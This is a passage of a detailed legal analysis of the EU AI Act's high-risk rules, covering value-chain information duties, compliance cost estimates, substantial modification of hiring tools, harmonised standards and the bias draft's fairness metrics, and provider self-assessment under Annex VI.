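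Article 25(2) applies when one company turns another's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for example by making a general chatbot into a recruitment tool. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider. Under the amendment, this help includes, where relevant, sufficient technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing and validation. The original provider does not have to give this help if it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

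The Act's list of fines did not previously cover these duties. In *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March that parliamentary officials wanted to make breaches punishable, and the final amendment does so. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. The new entry covers "providers and operators". A developer of a general-purpose model is a provider under the Act's definitions, but a company that only sells labelled CVs seems to be neither, so the fine, read literally, may not apply to it.

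A fine also does little to help a provider that cannot identify its suppliers. A CV tool may run on a chatbot service that uses another company's model, with a cloud company in between. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, compares two ways of getting information through such a chain. The provider could make a separate agreement with every company, or each company could collect the facts from its own supplier and pass them on. Article 25(4) mentions only agreements with the provider of the high-risk system, which suggests the first approach. Schnurr prefers the second because a provider cannot sign a contract with a company it does not know exists. AI agents make this harder, since an agent may use an outside web service whose owner does not know that it is contributing to a hiring decision.

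Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system, and to facts the provider needs for a specific legal obligation. This would protect suppliers from many vague requests, but the provider would depend on what each supplier in the chain had obtained by contract from its own suppliers, since the Act has almost no rules on those earlier exchanges. The paper belongs to a series by the think tank CERRE that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and large suppliers would benefit from the narrower reading.

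Trade secrets are a further difficulty, because a model's developer may refuse to show a customer its security weaknesses or data sources, even under a confidentiality agreement. Schnurr suggests that a trusted third party could verify this information, or that the developer could give it to an authority instead. The parties can arrange third-party verification by contract, but disclosure to an authority has no clear basis in Article 25(4), which requires the supplier to help the provider rather than an authority. While this remains unsettled, it is sensible for a provider to record what it asked for, what the supplier refused and which tests it ran itself to fill the gap.

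### What compliance costs

In its April 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that the provider of a high-risk system costing about €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. The underlying estimates came from a study by the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone, which multiplied the time needed for each task by a labour cost of €32 an hour. In that study, documentation and record-keeping cost €4,390, or about 137 hours of work, and all the requirements together cost about €29,300, or 17% of the cost of the system. The Commission's figure is lower partly because the Commission counted human oversight as a cost to users and assumed that companies would do some of the work without a law.

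The same study estimated that a new quality management system would cost far more, at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the draft law, warned in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) that a small or medium-sized company could face compliance costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. That is about the sum of the highest set-up cost and one year's maintenance. He estimated that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years.

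Researchers at CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had misread their study. The 17% was a maximum for companies that did none of the required work already, and it applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up 5% to 15% of all AI systems. This convincingly answers the €31 billion figure, but is less convincing on the €400,000. A medical device maker can extend its existing quality management system, but a start-up whose only product is a CV tool may have none, and even the lowest estimate for setting one up exceeds the €170,000 that the example system costs.

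The documentation estimate also depends on wages. At €64 an hour, which is not a high rate for engineers and lawyers, the same 137 hours would cost nearly €8,800. All these figures predate the final law and come from a time when few providers had to obtain information about a general-purpose model from its developer. In a recital to the 2026 amendment, the European Union calls the compliance burden "heavier than expected" but does not quantify it.

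### Simpler rules for smaller firms

Small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 employees and meet financial limits, may document their systems on a simplified form. The 2026 amendment extended this option to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 employees. The Commission must write the form, though the law sets no deadline, and notified bodies must accept it. A firm that uses the form must still provide information on all nine items in Annex IV, so the form can shorten the documentation without reducing the testing required.

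The concession on quality management is narrower. The 2024 law let only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, comply with some elements in a simplified way. The amendment extended this to all small and medium-sized enterprises without "partner" or "linked" enterprises, which EU rules define mainly by shareholdings. A start-up that is 30% owned by an industrial company would normally not qualify. A company with 300 employees can use the documentation form but not the simplified quality management, although every provider may scale its procedures to its size. This concession is the most relevant to the large sums in the cost studies, but some of the firms that may need it cannot use it. Its value also depends on Commission guidelines about which elements a firm may simplify.

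### When a changed system needs a new assessment

Osborne Clarke describes a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. After such a change, the system needs a new conformity assessment, even if it stays with the same deployer. For recruitment software, the provider decides whether its change is substantial and, if so, carries out the new assessment.

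The concept of substantial modification comes from product law. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes the Blue Guide's test, under which a change is substantial if it creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Under the Blue Guide, a manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect. The AI Act's definition is looser because it covers changes that "affect" compliance, which could in principle include improvements. If authorities read it that way, providers would have a reason to postpone corrections. Schnurr wants the Commission to exclude routine updates from the definition and to publish lists of changes that do and do not count. The Commission's guidelines on the subject were still pending in June 2026.

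A provider can avoid reassessment by planning a change in advance and describing in the technical file the change, its effect on performance, and the measures that will keep the system compliant. Article 43(4) expressly allows this for systems that continue to learn after release, such as a tool that adjusts its ranking each time a recruiter accepts or rejects a candidate. VDE's *Conformity assessment of high‑risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026), a summary by a German technical association, applies the exception to any change the provider determined and documented beforehand. The definition of "substantial modification" supports this reading because it excludes changes the provider planned in the initial assessment, whether or not the system learns by itself.

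Providers therefore have some control over how often they must reassess a system. A broad plan for changes needs more testing at the start but saves work later. If the plan is too vague, an authority may decide that the provider never really assessed the change.

### Three changes to a hiring tool

Schnurr uses a retailer's hiring tool to show how the rule might work. In one version, the personnel department regularly retrains the tool on the last twelve months of applications, and the tool's performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. If the provider planned this retraining and set limits on the shift, a shift within those limits needs no new assessment. If the tool's recall for one group falls below the limit, the retraining has gone beyond the plan and affected compliance. Because the retailer made the change, it would become the provider of the modified tool and have to carry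 out the assessment.

How far performance can drift over several updates depends on which version the plan uses as its baseline. Suppose the assessed version passes 88% of qualified applicants in one group, and the plan allows each retraining to lower this by up to two percentage points from the previous version. After five retrainings the rate could be 78% without any of them breaking the plan. If the plan instead compares every version with the one originally assessed, the rate can't fall below 86%. Schnurr suggests periodically checking whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, but acknowledges that this would add to the compliance burden. A fixed baseline would prevent much of the same drift with little extra work.

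Replacing the underlying language model is a bigger step. In Schnurr's example, the vendor installs a newer model that significantly changes the tool's accuracy, and whether the tool needs a new assessment depends on whether the initial one anticipated this change. The exception for systems that keep learning is a poor fit because the vendor has replaced the tool's main component and the tool itself has not learned anything. Annex IV requires a "detailed description" of planned changes, and it is hard to describe a model that does not exist yet, so it may not be enough for the provider to write in its file that it will install any successor model that passes the original tests. A swap that significantly alters accuracy is therefore likely to need a new assessment unless the plan is unusually specific about the tests and limits. The provider also has to know about the swap, so its agreement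 with the model's developer should require notice of new versions.

The new purpose is the clearest case. The retailer bought the tool to rank outside applicants for entry-level jobs, and now uses it to choose employees for promotion. It feeds in attendance records and performance reviews, which the vendor never used to train or test the tool, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Schnurr concludes that this is likely to be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not cover it. The retailer would again become the provider.

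A smaller change of purpose is harder to judge. If the retailer uses the unaltered tool for all its vacancies, including management jobs, the tool is still used for recruitment, and Schnurr considers the law unclear on such expansions. But the Act's definition of intended purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use" that the provider states, so if the vendor's documents limit the tool to entry-level jobs, ranking applicants for management jobs is outside the purpose the vendor assessed. The retailer might also lower the shortlist cut-off through a settings page that the vendor supplied. The vendor can hardly claim that it did not foresee this, and should have tested the tool across the range of cut-offs the page allows.

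The rule works less well when several systems depend on each other. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and passes the score to a second system, which sets the alarm thresholds for patients on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarms may now perform worse, because the second vendor tested them with the old scores. Neither vendor has substantially modified its own system, so nobody has to reassess the combination.

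### Systems released before the deadline

The grace period in Article 111(2) exempts a system released before the high-risk rules apply, along with later units of the same type and model, until the design changes significantly. The Act's 2024 recitals equate such a change with a substantial modification. But a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan in the initial conformity assessment, and an exempt system never had that assessment. Its provider cannot point to an assessed plan for retraining, so an authority would have to judge the change by its effects alone. The amendment's recital on the grace period is also unclear, because one sentence requires the design to remain "unchanged", while another ends the exemption only after a significant change. The law also does not explain what "type and model" means for software that the provider hosts online and updates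 every week.

The exemption gives providers a reason to release systems shortly before the deadline and then leave their design unchanged. A provider that discovers in 2029 that its exempt tool disadvantages older applicants may hesitate to redesign it, because a significant change would subject it to all the high-risk duties. Competitors that enter the market later must meet those duties from the start. Discrimination law, data protection law and the AI Act's bans still apply to the exempt tool, but its provider does not have to produce the test results and technical file that would make a breach easier to prove.

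The exemption may be short-lived for tools built on hosted language models. When the model's developer retires it, the tool's provider has to switch to another, and the exemption would probably end if the switch significantly changes how the tool performs. A provider that runs its own model can keep the design stable for much longer.

The 2024 law set a deadline of 2 August 2030 for public authorities' systems. The amendment postponed the other deadlines but did not change this one, which shortened the grace period for public-sector recruitment software from four years to two years and eight months. A provider that sells the same CV tool to a ministry and to supermarkets must bring the ministry's version into line by the 2030 deadline. It can sell that version to everyone or keep the old one for the supermarkets, which have no such deadline.

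## Technical standards and the legal protection they give

A provider that cannot use the grace period can avoid much of the argument over the Act's open wording by following a harmonised standard, which brings the presumption of conformity. But by early December 2026, the Commission had accepted only one standard for the AI Act. It covers the provider's quality management system and gives no protection for test results.

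### From request to Official Journal

The Commission starts the process by sending a standardisation request to CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, the three organisations that EU law recognises for this purpose. CEN and CENELEC are private associations of national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany. In June 2021 they set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) to work on AI. The Commission sent them its request on 22 May 2023, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The AI Act was still a draft then, so the Commission replaced the request in 2025 to match the final law. The requested standards cover risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

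National standards bodies appoint experts, who write the drafts in working groups. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission said that seven of its officials were following the committee as observers. These officials explain the law and comment on drafts, but they have no vote and do not write the text.

A finished draft goes to public enquiry. Each national body publishes it, collects comments from anyone interested and votes on it. Smith reported in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the enquiry on the quality management draft lasted 12 weeks, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. Another 17 organisations with partner or liaison status could comment but not vote.

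Normally the national bodies vote again on the revised text. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC allowed the AI standards to skip this formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive. They also turned to small drafting groups, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). Skipping the vote saves time, but the national bodies lose their chance to reject changes the committee makes after the enquiry.

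The Commission then assesses the standard. It often hires outside consultants for this, but for AI it relies on the AI Office and its own research centre. The assessors use a checklist that requires tests to be reproducible and the text to leave no room for arbitrary choices. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, a step known as citation. The Journal gives only the number and title, and the national bodies sell the text.

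ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, already describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. Using it could have saved much of this work, but the Commission rejected it as a basis for Article 17 because its overall objective and its definition of "risk" differ from those of the AI Act. For example, a company can manage the risks to its own business well and still sell a hiring tool that treats applicants unfairly.

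### What the presumption covers

Under the European Union's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024), following harmonised standards gives a presumption of conformity with the Act's requirements only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". A provider can follow part of a standard and get the presumption for that part. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that uses none has to justify its own solutions if an authority asks.

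The presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which can show that the provider did not really follow the standard or that the system breaches the requirement anyway. Suppose a cited standard prescribed a robustness test for CV-screening tools, and a tool that passed it still rejected applicants whose CVs used an unusual layout. The authority could use those rejections as evidence against the presumption. Article 79 provides for such cases by requiring authorities to report whether a breach results from shortcomings in a standard. Under Article 82, an authority can also demand corrections to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

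A successful challenge of this kind affects one system. The European Parliament or a member state can instead file a formal objection to the standard itself, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Withdrawal would end the presumption for every provider that relies on the standard.

Article 42 creates two presumptions of compliance that do not depend on harmonised standards. A system trained and tested on data that reflect its intended setting is presumed to comply with the part of Article 10 about that setting. A system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme can also be presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15. Neither presumption covers accuracy, robustness or human oversight.

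Under Article 41, the Commission can adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. It can do this only if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. The Official Journal must also not yet contain a standard for the requirement, and the Commission must not expect one within a reasonable period. A provider that departs from a common specification must show that its own solution is at least equivalent, so common specifications are harder to ignore than standards.

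The missed deadlines satisfy one of these conditions, but the drafts now in progress make it harder to argue that no standard is coming. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans for common specifications and was considering guidance instead. Guidance would explain how the Commission interprets the law but would not give providers a presumption of conformity.

### One standard in more than three years

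The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025 and later extended the deadline to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission blamed a shortage of expertise for the delays, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). CEN and CENELEC then set a new target of the fourth quarter of 2026, according to the Longterm Wiki.

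CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it on 14 October in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). That was almost three years and five months after the Commission requested the standard.

The table below shows the main standards relevant to the high-risk rules. Drafts have the prefix "prEN". The titles come from a July 2026 list in *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), on Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité. The enquiry dates come from DIN (2026) for risk management, iTeh's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) for logging, the Lithuanian Standards Board's *prEN 18282* (2026) for cybersecurity, and Napolitano's *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (2026) for bias.

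| Standard | Subject | Related article | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Cited 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | German enquiry closed 11 November 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Enquiry opened October 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data sets | 10 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Enquiry began 28 May 2026 |
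| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | Open for comment in Britain, no dates given |
| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision | 15 | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Lithuanian enquiry closed 14 July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | In development, July 2026 |

The Luxembourg list includes about half of the committee's 35 projects, and none of the listed titles mentions robustness. The draft standard on accuracy covers only systems that analyse images, so it would not help the provider of a tool that screens job applicants' CVs. ISO/IEC 23282, an international standard for evaluating language systems, is in development.

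EN 18286 took almost nine months from the end of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard in August 2027 and the bias standard in September or October. The rules apply to recruitment software from 2 December 2027, so providers would have two to four months to adapt. These dates may be optimistic, because EN 18286 covers company procedures, which are probably easier to agree on than ways to measure discrimination.

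Until then, providers have a standard for Article 17 but none for Articles 9 to 15. EN 18286 touches on those articles. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), which reports the views of the European consumer body ANEC, mentions measures on risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, but these are parts of a management system. If the provider of a CV tool follows the standard in full, an authority can presume that the company has adequate procedures for planning and approving tests, but does not have to presume that an 80% pass rate is high enough, that the test CVs were representative or that recruiters can spot the tool's mistakes. For some biometric systems, the lack of standards also affects whether a notified body has to take part in the assessment.

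Even the presumption for Article 17 lacks support in the literal 2024 wording of Article 40(1). That wording grants the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of the high-risk chapter (Articles 8 to 15) and for duties on general-purpose models, but Article 17 is in Section 3. The Commission nevertheless requested a standard for Article 17, and Smith says the draft is meant to provide a presumption for that article. A court might well accept that the presumption extends to Article 17, since citing the standard would otherwise achieve little.

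### The draft standard on bias

The bias draft, prEN 18283, most directly addresses how a provider should measure unfair treatment, which Article 10 leaves open. Napolitano describes its main steps. The provider identifies the groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. For each risk, it chooses and justifies a metric and sets the error it will tolerate before running any test. It records all of this in a "bias profile", which goes into the technical documentation.

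The tests must show that the system is acceptable, so a lack of evidence counts against the provider. The draft requires tests of the data and the system's output but only recommends tests of real-world outcomes. The provider of a CV-screening tool would have to check whom the tool recommends, but not whom employers go on to hire.

The draft does not choose the metric, and it acknowledges that a system cannot do equally well on all metrics. Napolitano's example shows why. Of 100 applicants with blue shoes, 50 are qualified, and of 100 with red shoes, 20 are, so the groups' base rates are 50% and 20%. If the tool recommends 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group, it recommends 45 blue-shoe applicants, 40 of them qualified, and 24 red-shoe applicants, 16 of them qualified.

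| Fairness metric | What must be equal | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Share of qualified applicants recommended | 80% | 80% |
| Predictive equality | Share of unqualified applicants recommended | 10% | 10% |
| Predictive parity | Share of recommended applicants who are qualified | 89% | 67% |
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants recommended | 45% | 24% |

The tool recommends qualified applicants at the same rate in both groups, and the same is true of unqualified applicants. Yet its recommendations are much less reliable for the red-shoe group. The provider could fix this by letting the tool recommend only two unqualified red-shoe applicants instead of eight. Sixteen of the 18 recommended would then be qualified, again 89%. But an unqualified applicant with blue shoes would be four times as likely to be recommended as one with red shoes, and the gap in overall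 recommendation rates would widen, with 45% of blue-shoe applicants recommended and 18% of red-shoe applicants.

No adjustment can remove the conflict. Let p be a group's base rate, r the share of its qualified applicants whom the tool recommends and f the share of its unqualified applicants whom it recommends. Then:

share of recommended applicants who are qualified = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

share of all applicants recommended = f + p(r − f)

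If r and f are the same in both groups but p differs, the first result also differs, unless the tool never recommends an unqualified applicant or never recommends a qualified one. The second result matches only if r equals f, which means the tool cannot tell qualified applicants from unqualified ones. A perfect tool would satisfy the first three metrics in the table but would still recommend 50% of one group and 20% of the other.

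The right fairness metric depends partly on whether the provider trusts its labels. Equal opportunity relies on recruiters' judgements of who is qualified, even if those judgements are prejudiced. Demographic parity avoids this reliance but can make the tool recommend people who are actually unqualified. An employer, a rejected applicant and a court could each defend a different metric.

The draft leaves this choice to the provider. The project's official scope, in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, even includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The Charter's list limits this freedom, since a provider cannot ignore ethnic origin, but it does not set an acceptable gap between groups. If the Commission cites the standard in this form, a provider could get the presumption of conformity for a tolerance it set itself. An authority that thought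 the gap too large would have to explain why the provider's justification was inadequate. The Commission's checklist may become an obstacle, because a free choice between conflicting metrics is hard to reconcile with a rule against arbitrary choices.

The risk management standard seems likely to take the same approach. A scope statement from BSI, the British standards body, appears to be for this draft. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels.

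### Private committees and fundamental rights

Critics object that private bodies should not write rules that people's rights depend on. *Standardised bias?*, an academic article on the role of standards bodies in the AI Act, questions whether standards on bias are feasible and whether these bodies have the legitimacy to set them. The objection is strongest where a standard sets a number or a metric, because a committee of experts would then decide how much unequal treatment the law allows. The draft standard on bias instead leaves that decision to the provider, which is even less accountable to the public than a committee.

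The evidence on who sits on the committee, JTC 21, is contradictory. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying, examined 143 members and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from academia and 9% from civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The Commission replied that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025.

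The two counts may differ because they group people differently. A self-employed consultant could be counted as "independent" in one and as a business representative in the other. Outsiders cannot easily check this, since the questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a login. The Commission holds no official statistics, and the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

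The Commission also argues that industry should play a central part, because writing technical standards requires people who know how to build the systems, and companies are the standards' main users. Four organisations represent small firms, consumers, environmental interests and workers. Their EU funding, which covers all standardisation and not just AI, ranges on average from €366,000 a year for the trade unions to €1.65 million for small firms. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. According to CEN-CENELEC (2026), all such organisations can send experts to any working group and comment on drafts, but they are only observers in the technical committees. They therefore cannot vote down the resulting standard.

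Corporate Europe Observatory wants the committee to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answers that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems. This is a good argument against barring people with an interest, but not against publishing whom they work for. The Commission says only that it would need to assess how publication would affect the standards bodies' business model. That model depends on selling standards, and a list of employers would hardly reduce sales.

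In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission called transparency a key principle of standard-setting and pointed to the code of conduct that participants must follow. The same code bars them from revealing who said what, or who the speaker works for, without consent.

### Free access to standards

Keeping a standard secret is harder to justify once it has legal effects. In 2016, in a case brought by the Irish company James Elliott Construction, the Court of Justice of the EU held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, even though private bodies write them. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, later asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld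 the refusal.

The Court of Justice overturned both decisions on 5 March 2024. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure because people may need to read a cited standard to know what the law requires. It did not decide whether copyright protects such standards, and it did not order the Commission to publish them all online. In late 2024, the international standards organisations ISO and IEC challenged the Commission's disclosure of standards containing their material in the General Court. That dispute could matter for AI because JTC 21 also considers international standards for adoption in Europe.

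The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the judgment does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. On that reading, the judgment required no disclosure for the AI Act until October 2026, and EN 18286 is now the only AI Act standard it covers. Anyone who wants to influence the risk management standard has to read the draft, which DIN sells from €173.40. BSI lets visitors to its website read and comment on drafts.

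Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. In May 2026, the Ombudsman raised concerns about access to agendas, minutes and the committee's membership (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2026), but two days later still called on the Commission to secure more openness from the standards bodies (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

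## Assessment by the provider itself

Article 43(2) prescribes internal control for every high-risk system in points 2 to 8 of Annex III. These points cover hiring, education, credit, welfare benefits and every other listed area except biometrics. The provider of a CV-screening tool therefore does its own assessment, and nobody outside the company has to check the result before release. The provider will probably have to do this assessment before many of the standards are ready.

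Internal control is the only procedure open to these providers. They can hire a consultant to examine a tool, but the AI Act does not let them replace internal control with a notified body's certificate. The amended text from Osborne Clarke makes one exception, for listed systems that are also covered by a product law in Section A of Annex I. Providers of those systems follow the procedure in that law. Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, for example, appears in Annex III but may also be a medical device.

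### The three checks in Annex VI

*Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* is only about 100 words long. For the CV tool, its three checks would work like this:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It confirms, for example, that it has a written procedure for testing each new version and that a named manager approves releases. A provider that follows EN 18286 can probably rely on the presumption of conformity here.
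2. The provider examines the technical file to decide whether the tool meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. In the earlier worked example, the tool had to pass at least 80% of qualified applicants in each group but passed only 75% in group B. The file would show this, and the provider would have no sound basis for declaring conformity until it had improved the tool and tested it again.
3. The provider verifies that the development process and the monitoring after release match the file. Suppose the file states that the developers never saw the test CVs, but the version history shows that they used some of them to adjust the ranking. The tool would then fail this check. Monitoring has not started before release, so the provider can only confirm that the tool will record the data its monitoring plan needs.

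In the second check, the provider examines the information in the file and does not have to test the tool again, so a mistake in the original test can carry over into the declaration. Annex VI does not require a separate assessment report or a reviewer who is independent of the developers, so a small company can ask the engineer who built the tool to assess it. Choosing someone else and keeping a dated record would be wiser, since an authority may later ask how the company reached its conclusion. *capAI* (2022), by Luciano Floridi and colleagues, proposes a fuller procedure with an internal review protocol and a scorecard for customers, neither of which the Act requires.

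### The declaration and the CE mark

After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity under Article 47. This machine-readable document names the system, the provider, any harmonised standards used and the person who signed. It must state that the provider issues it under its sole responsibility and that the system complies with the AI Act. If the system processes personal data, as a CV tool does, the declaration must also state that the system complies with EU data protection law, although the assessment under Annex VI does not cover this. The declaration does not have to include test results.

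The provider assumes responsibility for the system's compliance by drawing up the declaration. It must keep the declaration up to date and translate it into a language that the authorities in each country where it sells the system can easily understand. Importers and distributors must check for the declaration and the CE mark, but they do not have to repeat the assessment.

Article 48 requires a digital CE mark for systems that the provider supplies digitally, and users must be able to find it easily through the interface or a machine-readable code. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark. If a hiring tool's CE mark has no number, an employer can therefore tell that no notified body checked the tool. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) points out that the mark does not protect the provider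 against product liability claims.

### Listed systems that the provider considers low-risk

A provider can avoid the assessment altogether by concluding that its listed system is not high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system in Annex III that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption applies where the system meets any of four conditions:

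| Condition | Possible example in recruitment |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Software that converts CVs to one file format |
| It improves the result of a completed human activity | Software that corrects the grammar in a recruiter's finished report |
| It detects patterns in past decisions and does not replace or influence them without proper human review | Software that flags a recruiter who rejects unusually many applicants |
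| It performs a preparatory task | Software that translates CVs before a recruiter reads them |

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. A tool that scores or ranks applicants fits this definition, so its provider cannot use the exemption.

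Simpler tools are harder to classify. Suppose a program only extracts the years of experience from each CV, and the recruiter then filters out everyone with less than five. The provider could call this a narrow or preparatory task. But if the program misreads CVs with an unusual layout, the recruiter will reject some qualified applicants without reading their CVs. The wording of Article 6(3) also leaves room for argument about whether meeting one of its conditions is enough or whether the provider must separately show that there is no significant risk.

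The provider must document its reasoning before release, register the system and give the documentation to the authorities on request. In September 2023, while the legislature was still negotiating the exemption, more than 100 civil society organisations called for its removal because it would let companies decide whether the law applied to them. The profiling rule partly addresses this objection by keeping ranking and scoring tools in the high-risk class. Registration also gives authorities a list of exempt systems to check. In 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this registration, but the Parliament and Council kept it.

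If an authority finds that an exempt system is actually high-risk, Article 80 requires it to order the provider to comply. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified the system to avoid the requirements. A provider that made an honest mistake can therefore avoid a fine under that article by correcting it on time, which is fair where the conditions for exemption are unclear. But a provider also loses little by classifying a doubtful system as low-risk and waiting to see whether anyone objects, as long as its documentation makes the classification look sincere. The Commission can add conditions if reliable evidence shows that more systems are harmless, and it must delete a condition if evidence shows this is necessary to maintain the level of protection.

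### Emergency use before the assessment is complete

Article 46 allows a market surveillance authority to authorise a high-risk system in its own country before the conformity assessment is complete. The reasons must be exceptional and concern public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. A system that prioritises emergency calls during a flood might qualify, but a hiring tool is unlikely to. The authorisation is temporary, and the provider must complete the assessment without undue delay.

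The authority may authorise the system only if it concludes that the system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. A public authority must therefore judge an emergency system before use, which is not required for an ordinary hiring tool. The authority informs the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If any of them objects, the Commission decides whether the authorisation was justified.

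In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system first and request authorisation during or after its use. If authorisation is refused, they must stop using it immediately and discard all results. Discarding a ranking of emergency calls, for example, does not undo a decision to send an ambulance to one address before another. For AI in Section A products, only the emergency exceptions in the relevant product law apply.

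### The dispute over self-assessment

In the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 draft, the Commission defended internal control on the grounds that regulation was at an early stage, the AI sector was very innovative and "expertise for auditing is only now being accumulated". Checks by the provider, combined with strong enforcement after release, therefore seemed reasonable to it. In the draft's recitals, the Commission added that professional certifiers had more experience with product safety, where the risks are different, so it limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". Internal control is also cheaper and faster, especially for a provider that updates its tool often and would otherwise have to wait for an assessor.

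The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor disagreed in a joint opinion of June 2021, which recommended outside assessment for high-risk AI systems in general. They acknowledged that data protection law does not require outside assessment for high-risk processing of personal data, but argued that the risks of AI were not yet fully understood.

Without harmonised standards, outside assessors face the same uncertainty as providers, and a certificate from a body with little experience of AI could create false confidence. Yet the Act requires a notified body to take part in assessing biometric systems when there are no harmonised standards or common specifications, while providers of hiring tools still assess their own systems. Missing standards leave just as much room for judgement in both cases. The shortage of assessors may justify this difference for a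 time, but it does not make self-assessment more reliable.

In *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* (2021), Nathalie Smuha and colleagues also objected to the amount of discretion the draft gave providers. A provider interprets an open requirement, sets the threshold and decides whether its own product meets it. This creates a conflict of interest, because the provider earns nothing from the product until it is on sale. The main reply is that the provider knows the system best and bears legal responsibility for it. A notified body also has a conflict of interest, since the provider pays it, and Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised assessment by private bodies for this reason.

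Under Annex VI, the provider checks its quality management system only once, whereas a notified body that assesses a biometric system under Annex VII continues to audit the provider afterwards. Jacobs and colleagues criticize the one-time check, arguing that only repeated checks can show whether a company follows its own procedures and whether a system that keeps learning still complies. They work for Germany's national accreditation body, which would probably get more work if the law required more outside assessment, but the difference between the two annexes is plain from their wording.

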